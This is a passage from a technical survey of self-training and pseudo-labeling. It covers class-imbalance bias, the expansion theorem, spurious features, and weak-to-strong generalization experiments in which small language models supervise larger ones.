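Zhu and colleagues measure the effect with a benefit ratio, which is a class's accuracy gain from the unlabeled data divided by the gain it would get if all of that data had true labels. In a hypothetical example, accuracy on automobiles rises from 80% to 92% and would reach 95% with full labels, for a ratio of 0.8. Accuracy on dogs falls from 50% to 48% and would reach 85% with full labels, for a ratio of −0.06. The average accuracy still rises, so reporting only the average would hide the loss on dogs. The same ratio can be calculated for demographic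 groups, where unequal gains raise a question of fairness.

Their theory supports the explanation but does not prove that weak classes must get worse. It gives an upper limit on the error after one round of training on pseudo-labels, and the error can be low even when that limit is high. They also discuss two remedies, balancing the data and collecting more human labels. Both improve the first model where it is weakest, before it produces any pseudo-labels.

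### Correcting the skew at every step

Wang, Yin and Li (2024), in *Towards the Mitigation of Confirmation Bias in Semi-supervised Learning*, point to the random makeup of small batches as another source of skew. They define confirmation bias as a gap between predicted and true class proportions, which is narrower than the usual meaning because a model can predict the right proportions and still mislabel many images. In their simulation, a model of two equally common classes repeatedly draws labels from its own probabilities and trains on them.

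If the model starts at 50% for each class and draws a single label, class 1, a training step with a step size of 1 raises the probability of class 1 to 62%. If the labels came from the real, balanced data, the next step would on average push the score back by 0.12. But the model now draws class 1 with 62% probability, so the average push is zero, and the score wanders at random because nothing pulls it back to 50%. With 64 draws per step, the first step would typically move the favored class to only about 52%. Accordingly, the skew in the simulation grew more often with smaller batches, and also when the model started out more skewed.

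TaMatch rescales predictions as distribution alignment does, and also gives more weight in the loss to labels from classes the model predicts too rarely. It limits these weights because extreme ones made training unstable. When the class proportions are unknown, the target starts even across classes and drifts toward the model's own average prediction, so the correction fades. With the published settings of 262,144 steps and a decay of 0.99999, the even starting point would keep only about 7% of its influence by the end. If the model is still skewed late in training, the target becomes skewed too.

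The test errors below are for balanced CIFAR-100 with two labels per class, and for CIFAR-10 with an imbalance of 150 to 1 and at most 500 labels per class.

| Method | CIFAR-100, balanced | CIFAR-10, 150 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 29.6% | 34.6% |
| FreeMatch | 21.4% | 32.2% |
| TaMatch | 20.5% | 32.1% |

TaMatch and FreeMatch both beat FixMatch, but TaMatch's lead over FreeMatch is within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, rescaling alone gave 22.4% and weighting alone gave 23.3%, so each achieved most of the gain.

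### One class dominating the updates within an image

In segmentation, a single image can be as imbalanced as a whole dataset. A skin lesion may cover a small part of a photograph, but every pixel contributes to the update. Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation*, studied models that adapt to one unlabeled image by minimizing the entropy of their predictions and reset before the next image.

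Wang and colleagues analyze a simple case in which an update shifts the scores of all pixels by the same amount. Suppose the model predicts "background" for 900 pixels and "lesion" for 100, each with 65% confidence. Minimizing entropy pushes each pixel toward its current prediction with equal force, so every score shifts toward the majority class, background. The background pixels become more certain and the lesion pixels less so. Entropy is flat at an even split, so the lesion pixels' opposing push weakens as they approach 50%. Once they cross it, they push toward background too. The model provably ends up predicting background everywhere, even if background starts with a majority of one pixel. The proof covers only starting confidences up to about 68% and a shift that is identical for all pixels.

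In practice, one entropy step shifted the scores of all pixels by nearly the same amount. On skin lesions, this shared shift made up 99.2% of the change, measured by squared size. The combined pull of the background pixels was typically 17 times that of the lesion pixels.

Their remedy, BAPA, replaces entropy with hard pseudo-labels. It takes the most confident 20% of pixels in each predicted class, averages the loss within each class, and weights the two averages equally. It then updates only the two text vectors that describe the object and the background, and relabels the pixels after each of 20 steps. The table shows the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas.

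| Method | Skin lesions | Everyday objects | Prominent objects | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.486 | 0.532 | 0.200 | 0.610 |
| Entropy minimization on text vectors | 0.006 | 0.253 | 0.087 | 0.700 |
| BAPA without class balancing | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.084 | 0.476 |
| BAPA | 0.587 | 0.578 | 0.296 | 0.783 |

Without balancing, hard pseudo-labels were no safer than entropy. Relabeling made the imbalance much worse. On skin lesions, the unbalanced version scored 0.214 when it kept its first labels and 0.003 when it relabeled at every step, while with balancing, relabeling made almost no difference (0.586 and 0.587).

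Entropy minimization did help on pets, where the animal often fills most of the frame, so the harm depends on which class is in the majority and whether the first mask is roughly right. Another method scored 0.340 on prominent objects, beating BAPA. All the tests used one family of models, and several competing methods had to be adapted from image classification. BAPA can't restore a class that is missing from the first prediction. If the model labels every pixel "background", no lesion pixels enter the loss, and the updates can only reinforce the background.

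## Theory of when self-training corrects errors, 2020–2022

Lee's digit classifier made a quarter fewer test errors when trained on its own labels, but on imbalanced data, similar training often worsened performance on rare classes. Explaining when self-training corrects errors requires identifying what differs between such cases and making assumptions about the data. Amini and colleagues cite a proof that unlabeled data can't reduce the number of labels a learner is guaranteed to need without very strong assumptions about how the classes relate to the inputs.

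Before 2020, most theory of self-training covered linear classifiers on Gaussian data. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proposed an assumption that works for deep networks.

### The expansion theorem

In this theory, two images are neighbors if a small alteration to each can produce the same image. A class has expansion factor c if every sufficiently small group of its images has a neighborhood at least c times as large as the group. The neighborhood includes the group itself, so if c is 4, a group that makes up 2% of the class has neighbors that make up at least another 6%. Expansion is related to the cluster assumption because it rules out any small part of a class being cut off from the rest.

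The theorem has three conditions:

1. The classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels mislabels less than a third of every class.
2. Groups up to the size of the worst class's mislabeled share expand by a factor of more than 3.
3. Images from different classes are rarely neighbors. The number μ is an upper limit on the share of images that a small alteration could carry into another class.

The student minimizes a weighted sum of two quantities: how often it disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and how often a small alteration changes its prediction. The second is a form of consistency regularization. Wei and colleagues proved that the best such student satisfies

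student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × pseudo-labeler's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

where c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the mislabeled share of the worst class. At c = 3 the first fraction equals 1, so the theorem promises no improvement, and at c = 9 it equals a quarter.

### Why correct neighbors outvote wrong labels

Suppose there are 10,000 images in ten equal classes, and the first classifier mislabels 50 in each class, 500 in all. The expansion factor is 9, and no images from different classes are neighbors. For simplicity, consider only students that always give neighbors the same label. A student that labels every image correctly is one of these, and it disagrees with 500 pseudo-labels, so the student that best fits the pseudo-labels disagrees with at most 500 of them.

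Let v be the number of those 500 images that the student also gets wrong. Their neighborhood contains at least 9v images of the same classes, and the student must get all of them wrong too. At most 500 of these have wrong pseudo-labels, so the student contradicts at least 9v − 500 correct pseudo-labels, while agreeing with at most v wrong ones. Training can favor these errors only if 9v − 500 is no larger than v, which limits v to 62. By a similar count, the student makes at most 62 new errors on images that had correct pseudo-labels. The error therefore falls from 5% to at most 1.25%, which matches the formula.

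Without the consistency term, the student could copy all 500 wrong labels without penalty. The theorem therefore helps explain methods like FixMatch, but not plain pseudo-labeling. Heavier alterations give each image more neighbors, which raises c and may partly explain why FixMatch needs them. Alterations heavy enough to make a cat look like a dog would presumably raise μ.

### Two ways to break the conditions

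The number of errors in each class matters more than the total. Suppose the first classifier labels 600 of the 1,000 cats "dog" and gets everything else right. Its overall error is 6%, barely higher than before. But a student that calls every cat a dog disagrees with 400 pseudo-labels, while a student that calls every cat a cat disagrees with 600. Training therefore selects the wrong student, and the error rises to 10%.

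Even a small number of errors can also survive if they have no correct neighbors. Suppose the classifier mislabels only 50 cats as dogs, all of them photographed in snow, and no alteration connects them to the other cats. The errors make up 5% of the class, but the expansion factor for this group is 1, so a student that keeps the label "dog" for all 50 is perfectly consistent.

The theorem also leaves out much of what happens in practice. It describes the student with the lowest possible objective value, not the one that gradient descent finds. It assumes fixed pseudo-labels, whereas many methods relabel constantly. This difference can matter, as *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that a language model's training stayed stable with labels fixed in advance but not with continual relabeling. Expansion, if it holds at all, holds only for the full range of possible images.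 The photographs in any real training set are too far apart to be neighbors, so the argument relies on the network to generalize between them.

### Tests of the theorem

Checking expansion requires access to every possible image, so Wei and colleagues used images from a generator instead of real ones. They trained a classifier on 1,000 generated images from each of ten broad classes, and it mislabeled 6.26% of new ones. Then, for each of 200 images per class, they searched for a similar-looking image that the classifier mislabeled. They found one for 20% of the images. The neighborhood of the mislabeled set was therefore about 3.2 times as large as the set itself, just above the required factor of 3.

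At c = 3.2, the minimum reduction the theorem would guarantee is less than a tenth of the errors. Self-training with consistency regularization removed almost a third, lowering the error to 4.31%. The student corrected 67% of the mislabeled images that the search had found, and did so more often when they were closer to an image the first classifier had labeled correctly. This supports the proposed mechanism. However, the search may have missed some neighbors, and the measurement covers the mislabeled set as a whole, which can expand by a factor of 3.2 and still contain a group like the cats in snow.

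The researchers also trained classifiers on a labeled dataset and adapted them to a different, unlabeled one. The table shows accuracy on the unlabeled dataset. The full objective lets the student ignore some pseudo-labels and adds a term that makes predictions more robust.

| Labeled → unlabeled data | First classifier | Pseudo-labels only | With consistency | Full objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
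| MNIST digits → house numbers | 35.8% | 38.3% | 41.7% | 46.8% |
| MNIST digits → digits on colored backgrounds | 57.3% | 60.7% | 79.8% | 93.8% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 58.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 67.0% |
| Synthetic → real traffic signs | 77.8% | 85.7% | 90.5% | 95.4% |
| House numbers → MNIST digits | 85.4% | 92.3% | 97.6% | 98.9% |

Most of these figures come from a single run, at its best point. They fit the theory in two ways. Adding consistency raised accuracy in every case, though by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, and the weakest starting classifier ended up weakest. But the digits on colored backgrounds did not meet the theorem's first condition. The starting classifier mislabeled 42.7% of them overall, so it must have mislabeled at least that share of some digit, well over a third. The error still fell to 6.2%, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for self-training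 to work.

### Unlearning a spurious feature

The initial classifier can make systematic errors because it relies on a feature that happens to accompany a class in the labeled data. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, asked whether self-training on unlabeled data that lacks this correlation would remove or strengthen that reliance.

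In the simplest setting that Chen and colleagues studied, a linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the class from its sign. The signal x₁ follows a bell curve centered on γ for one class and −γ for the other. The spurious feature x₂ follows a bell curve centered on zero for both classes, so it carries no information about the class in the unlabeled data. Training lowers the average of exp(−|score|), which behaves much like entropy. They showed that this is equivalent to pseudo-labeling with new labels after every gradient step. Each step also rescales the weights to a fixed length, so when the weight on x₂ shrinks, the weight on x₁ grows.

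This loss has no term specific to the spurious feature, but minimizing it can still push w₂ toward zero. Suppose the signal contributes 3 to an image's score, and the spurious feature adds or subtracts 1 at random. The average loss is (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²)/2 ≈ 0.077. Without the spurious feature it would be e⁻³ ≈ 0.050, so training on confident images like this one lowers w₂. If the signal contributes nothing, the loss is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 with the spurious feature and 1 without it, so training on uncertain images like this one raises w₂.

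Even when the average loss starts low, a few uncertain images can outweigh the confident ones. Suppose the signal contributes 10 to the classifier's output on 99 images and nothing on one other. If a spurious feature adds ±1 to each output, the total loss of the 99 rises by only about 0.002, because the classifier is already so confident about them that their gradients are close to zero. The loss of the remaining image falls by 0.63. Training therefore increases the spurious weight, even though the classifier was right about 99 of the 100 images. The proof excludes such data by requiring that examples range gradually from confident to uncertain.

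Under this requirement, self-training drives the spurious weight to zero if the initial classifier is accurate enough, and in the bell-curve setting the classifier converges to the best possible one. If every feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the weights have length 1, the theorem's formula allows a starting error of only about 0.6%.

Chen and colleagues then tested neural networks that started with far more errors. In one experiment, hair color matched gender perfectly in the labeled portraits but not in the unlabeled ones. In the others, color matched the digit in most labeled images but was unrelated to it in the unlabeled ones.

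| Task | Accuracy before self-training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in portraits | 81% | 88% |
| Ten digits, color matched 95% of the time | 82% | 91% |
| Ten digits, color matched 97% of the time | 72% | 67% |

Raising the match between color and digit by two points turned a nine-point gain into a five-point loss. This is good evidence for a tipping point, but the worse classifier was less accurate and more dependent on color, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

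In a version with two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, self-training corrected the network's predictions on 349 of 10,000 test images and made 86 correct predictions wrong. For 271 of the 349 corrected images, the predictions became more confident on average and varied less with color, as the theory predicts.

### How accurate the first model must be

Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, derived a condition on the initial classifier for data with no spurious feature. The two classes form two round clusters on opposite sides of the origin. The classifier is linear, so its error depends only on the angle between its weights and the line through the cluster centers.

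Each training step labels a fresh batch of unlabeled examples, takes a gradient step on those labels and rescales the weights to length 1. Correct labels tend to turn the weights toward the right direction, and wrong ones can turn them away. Frei and colleagues proved that the correct labels prevail if the starting error is at most

R² / (72 C U′)

Here C depends on the loss function and is 1 for the exponential loss. R and U′ are defined so that, when the data are projected onto any two dimensions, the density is at least 1/U′ within a distance R of a cluster's center. When the correct labels prevail, the angle shrinks and the error stays below the limit, so the same holds at the next step. With enough unlabeled data, the classifier gets as close as desired to the best possible one.

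For bell-curve clusters with a standard deviation of 1, the limit is about 0.16% at the most favorable R. Even the best possible classifier has a higher error than that unless the cluster centers are nearly six standard deviations apart. The real requirement is probably much looser, since the proof uses conservative bounds and doesn't show that the loop fails above the limit. In the simplified version of Scudder's machine, the loop started with an error of 15.9% and settled at 16.0%.

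If the clusters are far enough apart, the number of labels needed for a good enough starting model is proportional to the number of input features and doesn't increase with the final accuracy wanted. Unlabeled data provide the remaining improvement, but getting ten times closer to the best error takes about a hundred times as many unlabeled examples. Frei and colleagues acknowledge that clustering methods designed for bell-curve data need fewer.

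In *How does unlabeled data improve generalization in self-training?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) moved from linear classifiers to neural networks with one hidden layer. They proved that repeated self-training converges, and that its speed and accuracy both improve in the order of 1/√M, where M is the number of unlabeled examples.

### Real errors cluster

The results of Wei, Chen, Frei and their colleagues cover different settings, but all require the first model's errors to be few and to lie where correctly labeled or confident examples can counteract them. Blum and Mitchell had met this requirement by assuming that one classifier's mistakes were random with respect to the other's view. Chen and colleagues point out that a classifier relying on a spurious feature makes mistakes that depend on the input, which is the harder and more realistic case.

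Several experiments described earlier violate the theorem's condition. In the CReST experiments, FixMatch got about 92% of the rarest class wrong, far above the limit of one third. Images from unknown classes, like the trucks among the animals, have no correctly labeled neighbors. *The Rich Get Richer* found that unlabeled data helped least on the classes where the first model was weakest, as one would expect from the theorem.

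*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) adapts the expansion theorem to rare classes by weighting mistakes according to class. The weighted version still requires an expansion factor above 3 and a pseudo-labeler with a small weighted error, so it offers little help when the pseudo-labeler misses most of a heavily weighted rare class.

A confidence threshold doesn't supply the missing condition either. In the sky experiments by Bou Dagher and colleagues, 97.7% of the accepted pseudo-labels were correct when 40% of the images had human labels, but the rejected predictions were much less accurate, and self-training still brought only limited gains. The errors in the expansion theorem include those on images a threshold would reject. If errors cluster among the mixed cloud scenes, a threshold removes many of the wrong labels there, but also correct labels that could have outweighed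 the remaining wrong ones.

*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) found clustered errors even when a separate model supplied the first labels. A language model labeled some nodes in a graph, such as a set of linked documents, and a smaller model trained on those labels and extended them to other nodes. The language model's labels were reliable in some regions of the graph and poor in others. Applying one correction to the whole graph lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points across five datasets, probably because it corrected too little in the hardest regions. The proposed method instead sets each region's confidence threshold based on how reliable the original labels are there.

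### Why more rounds can hurt

Frei and colleagues' classifier keeps improving with more rounds, but newer theory shows that more rounds don't always help. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, in the case where there are more input features than training examples. The first model fits noisy human labels. In each later round, the current model labels fresh inputs, and a new model trains on those labels alone.

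When there are fewer examples than features, each new model recovers only part of the previous one. Noise in the weights is spread over all directions, so every round removes much of it. The signal fades more slowly if it lies in a direction where the inputs vary a lot.

The table applies Wu and colleagues' formulas to a made-up case with twice as many features as examples. The inputs' variance is 25 times as large in the signal's direction as in any other, the signal's weight is 1, and the variance of the noise in the human labels is 4. Errors are averages of the squared error on new inputs.

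| Rounds of self-training | Error from noise and sampling | Error from lost signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.04 | 0.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.14 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 7.87 | 7.89 |

Three rounds remove almost three quarters of the error, but by round 20 the error is nearly twice its starting value. It eventually approaches 25, the error of a model that always predicts zero. The first model here is good, so a good start does not make unlimited repetition safe. Wu and colleagues propose a way to estimate the best stopping point from the training data.

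If there are at least as many examples as features, each new model is identical to the previous one, so repeating self-training neither helps nor hurts. Kumar and colleagues had similarly found that self-training with soft labels leaves the model unchanged.

The result doesn't transfer directly to classification. A linear classifier's predictions depend on the direction of its weights, not their length, so a signal that shrinks evenly wouldn't change them, and Frei and colleagues rescale the weights anyway. But Wu and colleagues also show that repetition keeps strong directions and suppresses weak ones. A classifier that needs a weak feature to recognize an unusual cat could lose that feature. Ordinary self-training keeps its human labels in every round, which should slow the loss, although the formulas don't cover that case.

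## Strong students that copy their supervisor's errors, 2023 onward

In most of the experiments described so far, the teacher was about as capable as the student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained students far more capable than their teachers. The researchers expected that people would one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a small language model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. A large pretrained student may already have features that point to the right answer where the supervisor's label is wrong. Training on the label can bring out that knowledge or teach the student the supervisor's mistake.

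### The setup and the performance gap recovered

The experiment has three steps:

1. Split a labeled dataset in half, and fine-tune (train further) a small pretrained model on the true labels of the first half. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Let the supervisor label the second half, and fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

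The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three accuracies:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In a side experiment with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a simple classifier on top of a newer network that had learned its features without labels. It reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels, so the PGR is 7.6/18.3, or about 42%. A student that copied AlexNet perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

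The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. On 22 language tasks, all converted to two-way choices such as whether an answer is correct, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. Students did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot responses people preferred, recovering about 10% of the gap.

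On chess puzzles, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but near zero with the smallest supervisors. Some strong students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than they had before fine-tuning.

### How much the students copied

Burns and colleagues measured copying by the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer, which they call agreement. With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task. Agreement on correct answers cannot exceed the supervisor's accuracy, so the excess must come from shared mistakes.

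Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of questions with two possible answers, and the student keeps 95% of its right answers and copies half of its wrong ones. The student's accuracy and its agreement with the supervisor are then both 81.5%. If the student copies only a fifth of the wrong answers, its accuracy rises to 90.5% and agreement falls to 72.5%. On such questions, agreement is lower than the student's accuracy exactly when the student copies fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

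The student copied more of its supervisor's errors as training went on. When the student was only slightly larger than the supervisor, its accuracy usually rose throughout training, but when it was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The decline came from learning the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes, not from memorizing individual labels, because the student had not yet seen any example twice.

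On the language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when the student best matched the weak labels on held-out examples. On the preference task, the gain was about 5 points. These figures estimate how much copying the supervisor's errors lowers PGR, but the stopping rule can't be used in practice because it requires the true labels that the weak labels are supposed to replace.

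### The confidence loss

To reduce the copying, Burns and colleagues let the student train partly on its own predictions:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, f is the probability the student gives to "correct", and w is the probability the supervisor gives. The hard label h is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the formula is the same as a single loss with a mixed target:

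L = CE(f, (1 − α) w + α h)

The second part of the target is a pseudo-label that the student recomputes at every step, as in Lee's method. Its weight, α, rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students, and to 0.5 for the others, over the first fifth of training. At α = 1 the formula would be pure self-training. The loss is also closely related to entropy minimization.

Suppose the supervisor gives an incorrect answer a 0.70 probability of being correct, and the student gives it 0.40. With ordinary fine-tuning, the derivative of the loss is 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30, which pushes the student toward the mistake. With α = 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5, the target is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. The derivative is then 0.40 − 0.175 = +0.225, which pushes the student away from the mistake.

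If the student had started at 0.60, the target would be 0.925, and the push toward the mistake would be more than three times as strong as with the supervisor's label alone. Because the loss reinforces whichever answer the student already favors, it should help if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor, and do harm otherwise.

The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, but with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with the supervisor less, mainly on the questions that the supervisor got wrong, and in a few of the most successful cases agreement fell below the student's accuracy. For large gaps between supervisor and student, choosing the stopping point by true accuracy instead of by the weak labels added 15 points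 of PGR with ordinary fine-tuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

Burns and colleagues had roughly balanced the two classes beforehand, so they adjust the threshold to give exactly half of each batch the hard label 1. Like distribution alignment, this keeps the student from drifting toward one class, and it requires knowing the true class proportions. It made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few. They consider it practical only for tasks with few classes.

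EleutherAI, an open-model research group, repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 and 0.079 in two tests). The original experiments had also shown little effect at this size gap, so the replication did not test the figure of nearly 80%.

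### Which older remedies carried over

Burns and colleagues also tried several established defenses against wrong labels, without tuning them fully. A strict confidence threshold kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, for example 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate. The threshold may have discarded too many useful examples. Poor calibration was not the reason, because the supervisors' labels were typically well calibrated.

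Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, describe another drawback of filtering. On mathematics problems, removing wrong labels also lowered the quality of the remaining questions, and students then generalized poorly to hard questions. The paper's two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and it reached a PGR of up to 100% on some models.

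Several other defenses brought no gain:

- a moving average of the student's weights
- a penalty for answering reworded versions of a question differently, tested on some of the language tasks
- stronger weight decay and dropout
- a loss function designed to tolerate noisy labels

Adding random noise to the weak labels made the student copy them less, especially early in training, but did not improve its final accuracy.

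In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), students trained with reverse cross-entropy consistently outperformed those trained with the standard loss, while the confidence loss, tested on small models from the GPT-2 series, helped only slightly. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the prediction p and the label y, changing the loss from −Σ y ln p to −Σ p ln y. If the supervisor gives a class 0.99 and the student gives it 0.01, the derivative with respect to that class's score has a magnitude of 0.98 with the standard loss and about 0.05 with the reverse one. Training therefore hardly changes a student that confidently disagrees with its supervisor, much as with the squared-error loss in MixMatch.

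Two more approaches helped on particular tasks. On chess, Burns and colleagues trained two models of intermediate size before the largest, each on the previous model's labels. This raised PGR, especially for large students, but helped little on the language tasks and not at all on the preference task. For the preference task, they first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot responses without using the preferences. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, probably because it strengthened relevant features without exposing the student to any wrong labels.

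### Errors that a student can reproduce

A supervisor's error rate does not determine how much its student gains. Burns and colleagues showed this by constructing labels with different kinds of errors. They took the features that a language model computes for a set of science questions and trained linear classifiers on them. The supervisors used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. They compared three kinds of labels:

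| Errors in the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Made by a supervisor with fewer features | Little better than the supervisor |
| Placed at random, at the same rate | Much more accurate than the labels |
| Made by a supervisor with 300 features, plus random errors | About as accurate as that supervisor |

In the last case, the student kept the systematic errors and removed the random ones, which have mostly correct neighbors in the sense of the expansion theorem.

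The researchers then made copying as easy as possible on the language tasks by adding the supervisor's label to the text of every question. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. In another test, they flipped the labels of the longest questions to match a real supervisor's error rate. Students learned these errors much faster than the real supervisor's.

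However, larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had the capacity to copy more and received the same training. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least from limited data. They warn against relying on this, because future models that have learned from large amounts of human text may predict people's mistakes easily. A human supervisor could then be easier to copy than the small models in these experiments were.

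### Why self-training resembles the easiest case to copy

None of these experiments isolates self-training, but they suggest that a self-trained student can reproduce nearly all of its teacher's errors. In self-training, the wrong labels come from the learner's own features. If the student also starts from the teacher's weights, it agrees with every label before training begins. The large students trained by a small supervisor had features that differed from the supervisor's, which may partly explain why they copied fewer of its errors.

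Later theory makes the comparison more precise. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) ties the student's gain to its misfit, meaning how far its predictions remain from the supervisor's labels after training. In the simplest case, the student predicts a number by combining a fixed set of features, and some combination of them gives the true answer. The supervisor's error then splits into a part that the student's features can express and a part that they can't. Training on plenty of labels keeps the first part and drops the second. The two parts are at right angles, so by the Pythagorean theorem

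supervisor's squared error = student's squared error + squared misfit

If the part of the supervisor's error that the student can express has length 4, and the perpendicular part that it can't express has length 3, the supervisor's squared error is 25 and the student's is 16. The gain of 9 equals the misfit between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. In self-training, the supervisor's predictions are a combination of the student's features, so the misfit and the gain are both zero.

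*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the relationship to classification with cross-entropy. Its result for realistic models applies to weighted combinations of several strong models and includes an error term that shrinks as more models are added.

Experiments with language models also show that students gain less accuracy from supervisors similar to themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), four weak models each supervised three stronger ones on 15 language tasks, and the gain was larger when the two models' predictions were less alike before training. A student that is 60% accurate can reach 75% by learning from a 70% accurate supervisor, provided that each is right on questions the other gets wrong. A model that supervises itself can't improve this way because student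 and supervisor get the same questions wrong.

EleutherAI also tested self-training on top of weak supervision. The student relabeled its own training set, and a fresh copy of the same model trained on the new labels. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. The researchers expected that many more rounds would lead the model toward whatever pattern it learns most easily, whether or not that pattern is the intended task.

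*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) contains an apparent exception. Fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter language model on its own answers to multiple-choice questions raised its average accuracy from 43.1% to 49.0%. But training on the true answers raised it only to 49.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from something other than correct labels, perhaps practice with the question format.

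### Which errors students inherit

A large network can express almost anything, so the split between expressible and inexpressible errors is too coarse for it. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) instead sorts errors by whether they line up with the principal directions of the student's features, along which the features vary most. The student may fit all of the supervisor's errors on its training examples, but only those that line up with these directions carry over to new inputs. In a worked example, the student repeated the part of the supervisor's error that followed the true label and corrected the part that was random.

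*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar result for linear regression with many features. The student inherits the teacher's error one for one in the directions it learns and filters out the teacher's noise in the rest. But if the teacher lacks a feature, the student also misses that part of the answer, even though it could have learned it from true labels.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can outperform its teacher in three ways:

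- It uses stronger regularization, which makes up for a teacher that used too little.
- Its regularization suits the target better than the teacher's does.
- It learns easy features from the teacher's labels and already has the harder ones from its own pretraining.

The third way is not possible when a model labels its own training data, because teacher and student have the same pretraining. The first two are still possible, and they may explain why regularization mattered so much for the self-trained networks in earlier sections.

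A language model may pick up an error from its teacher even if it rarely makes that error at first. *ErrOPD* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own outputs and trains to match the teacher's probabilities on them. If the student already made a particular error of the teacher's in at least 0.11% of its outputs, training raised the rate within 42 steps to at least half the teacher's. The error did not transfer to a student that did not already make it. The threshold was between 0.05% and 0.11% for one student model and between 0.09% and 0.33% for another. The student trains only on its own outputs, so an error that almost never appears in them gets almost no reinforcement. Self-training lacks this protection because the student begins with the teacher's errors.

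A student can also pick up a teacher's error while learning a related behavior. In one test, the student often continued past the end of a list, while the teacher stopped, but sometimes too early. Training stopped the student from running on but made it tend to stop too early. Training with a teacher that didn't stop too early corrected the student equally well without passing on anything harmful.

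### Stopping time and the number of labels

Theory also supports Burns and colleagues' finding that students copy more as training goes on. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyzes a nonlinear student that learns from a linear teacher. It proves that, with abundant data, the student at some point early in training fits every correctly labeled example and none of the wrongly labeled ones. Stopping at that point keeps the labeling errors out of the student's predictions.

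Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated how much a student can gain by stopping training at the right time, in networks with one hidden layer of fixed random features. In the best case, the student's error shrinks in proportion to the square of the teacher's. If the constant were 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 would produce a student with an error of 0.01. The best case requires a simple kind of target and a suitable stopping time; otherwise, the gain is smaller or disappears.

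The number of pseudo-labels can have the same effect as the stopping time. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression in which the teacher and the student are the same kind of model and train to convergence. The student beats the teacher only with an intermediate number of pseudo-labels. With too few, it learns too little of the signal, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's noise. In this setting, a model can therefore improve on its own labels only because a shortage of data prevents it from copying them exactly.

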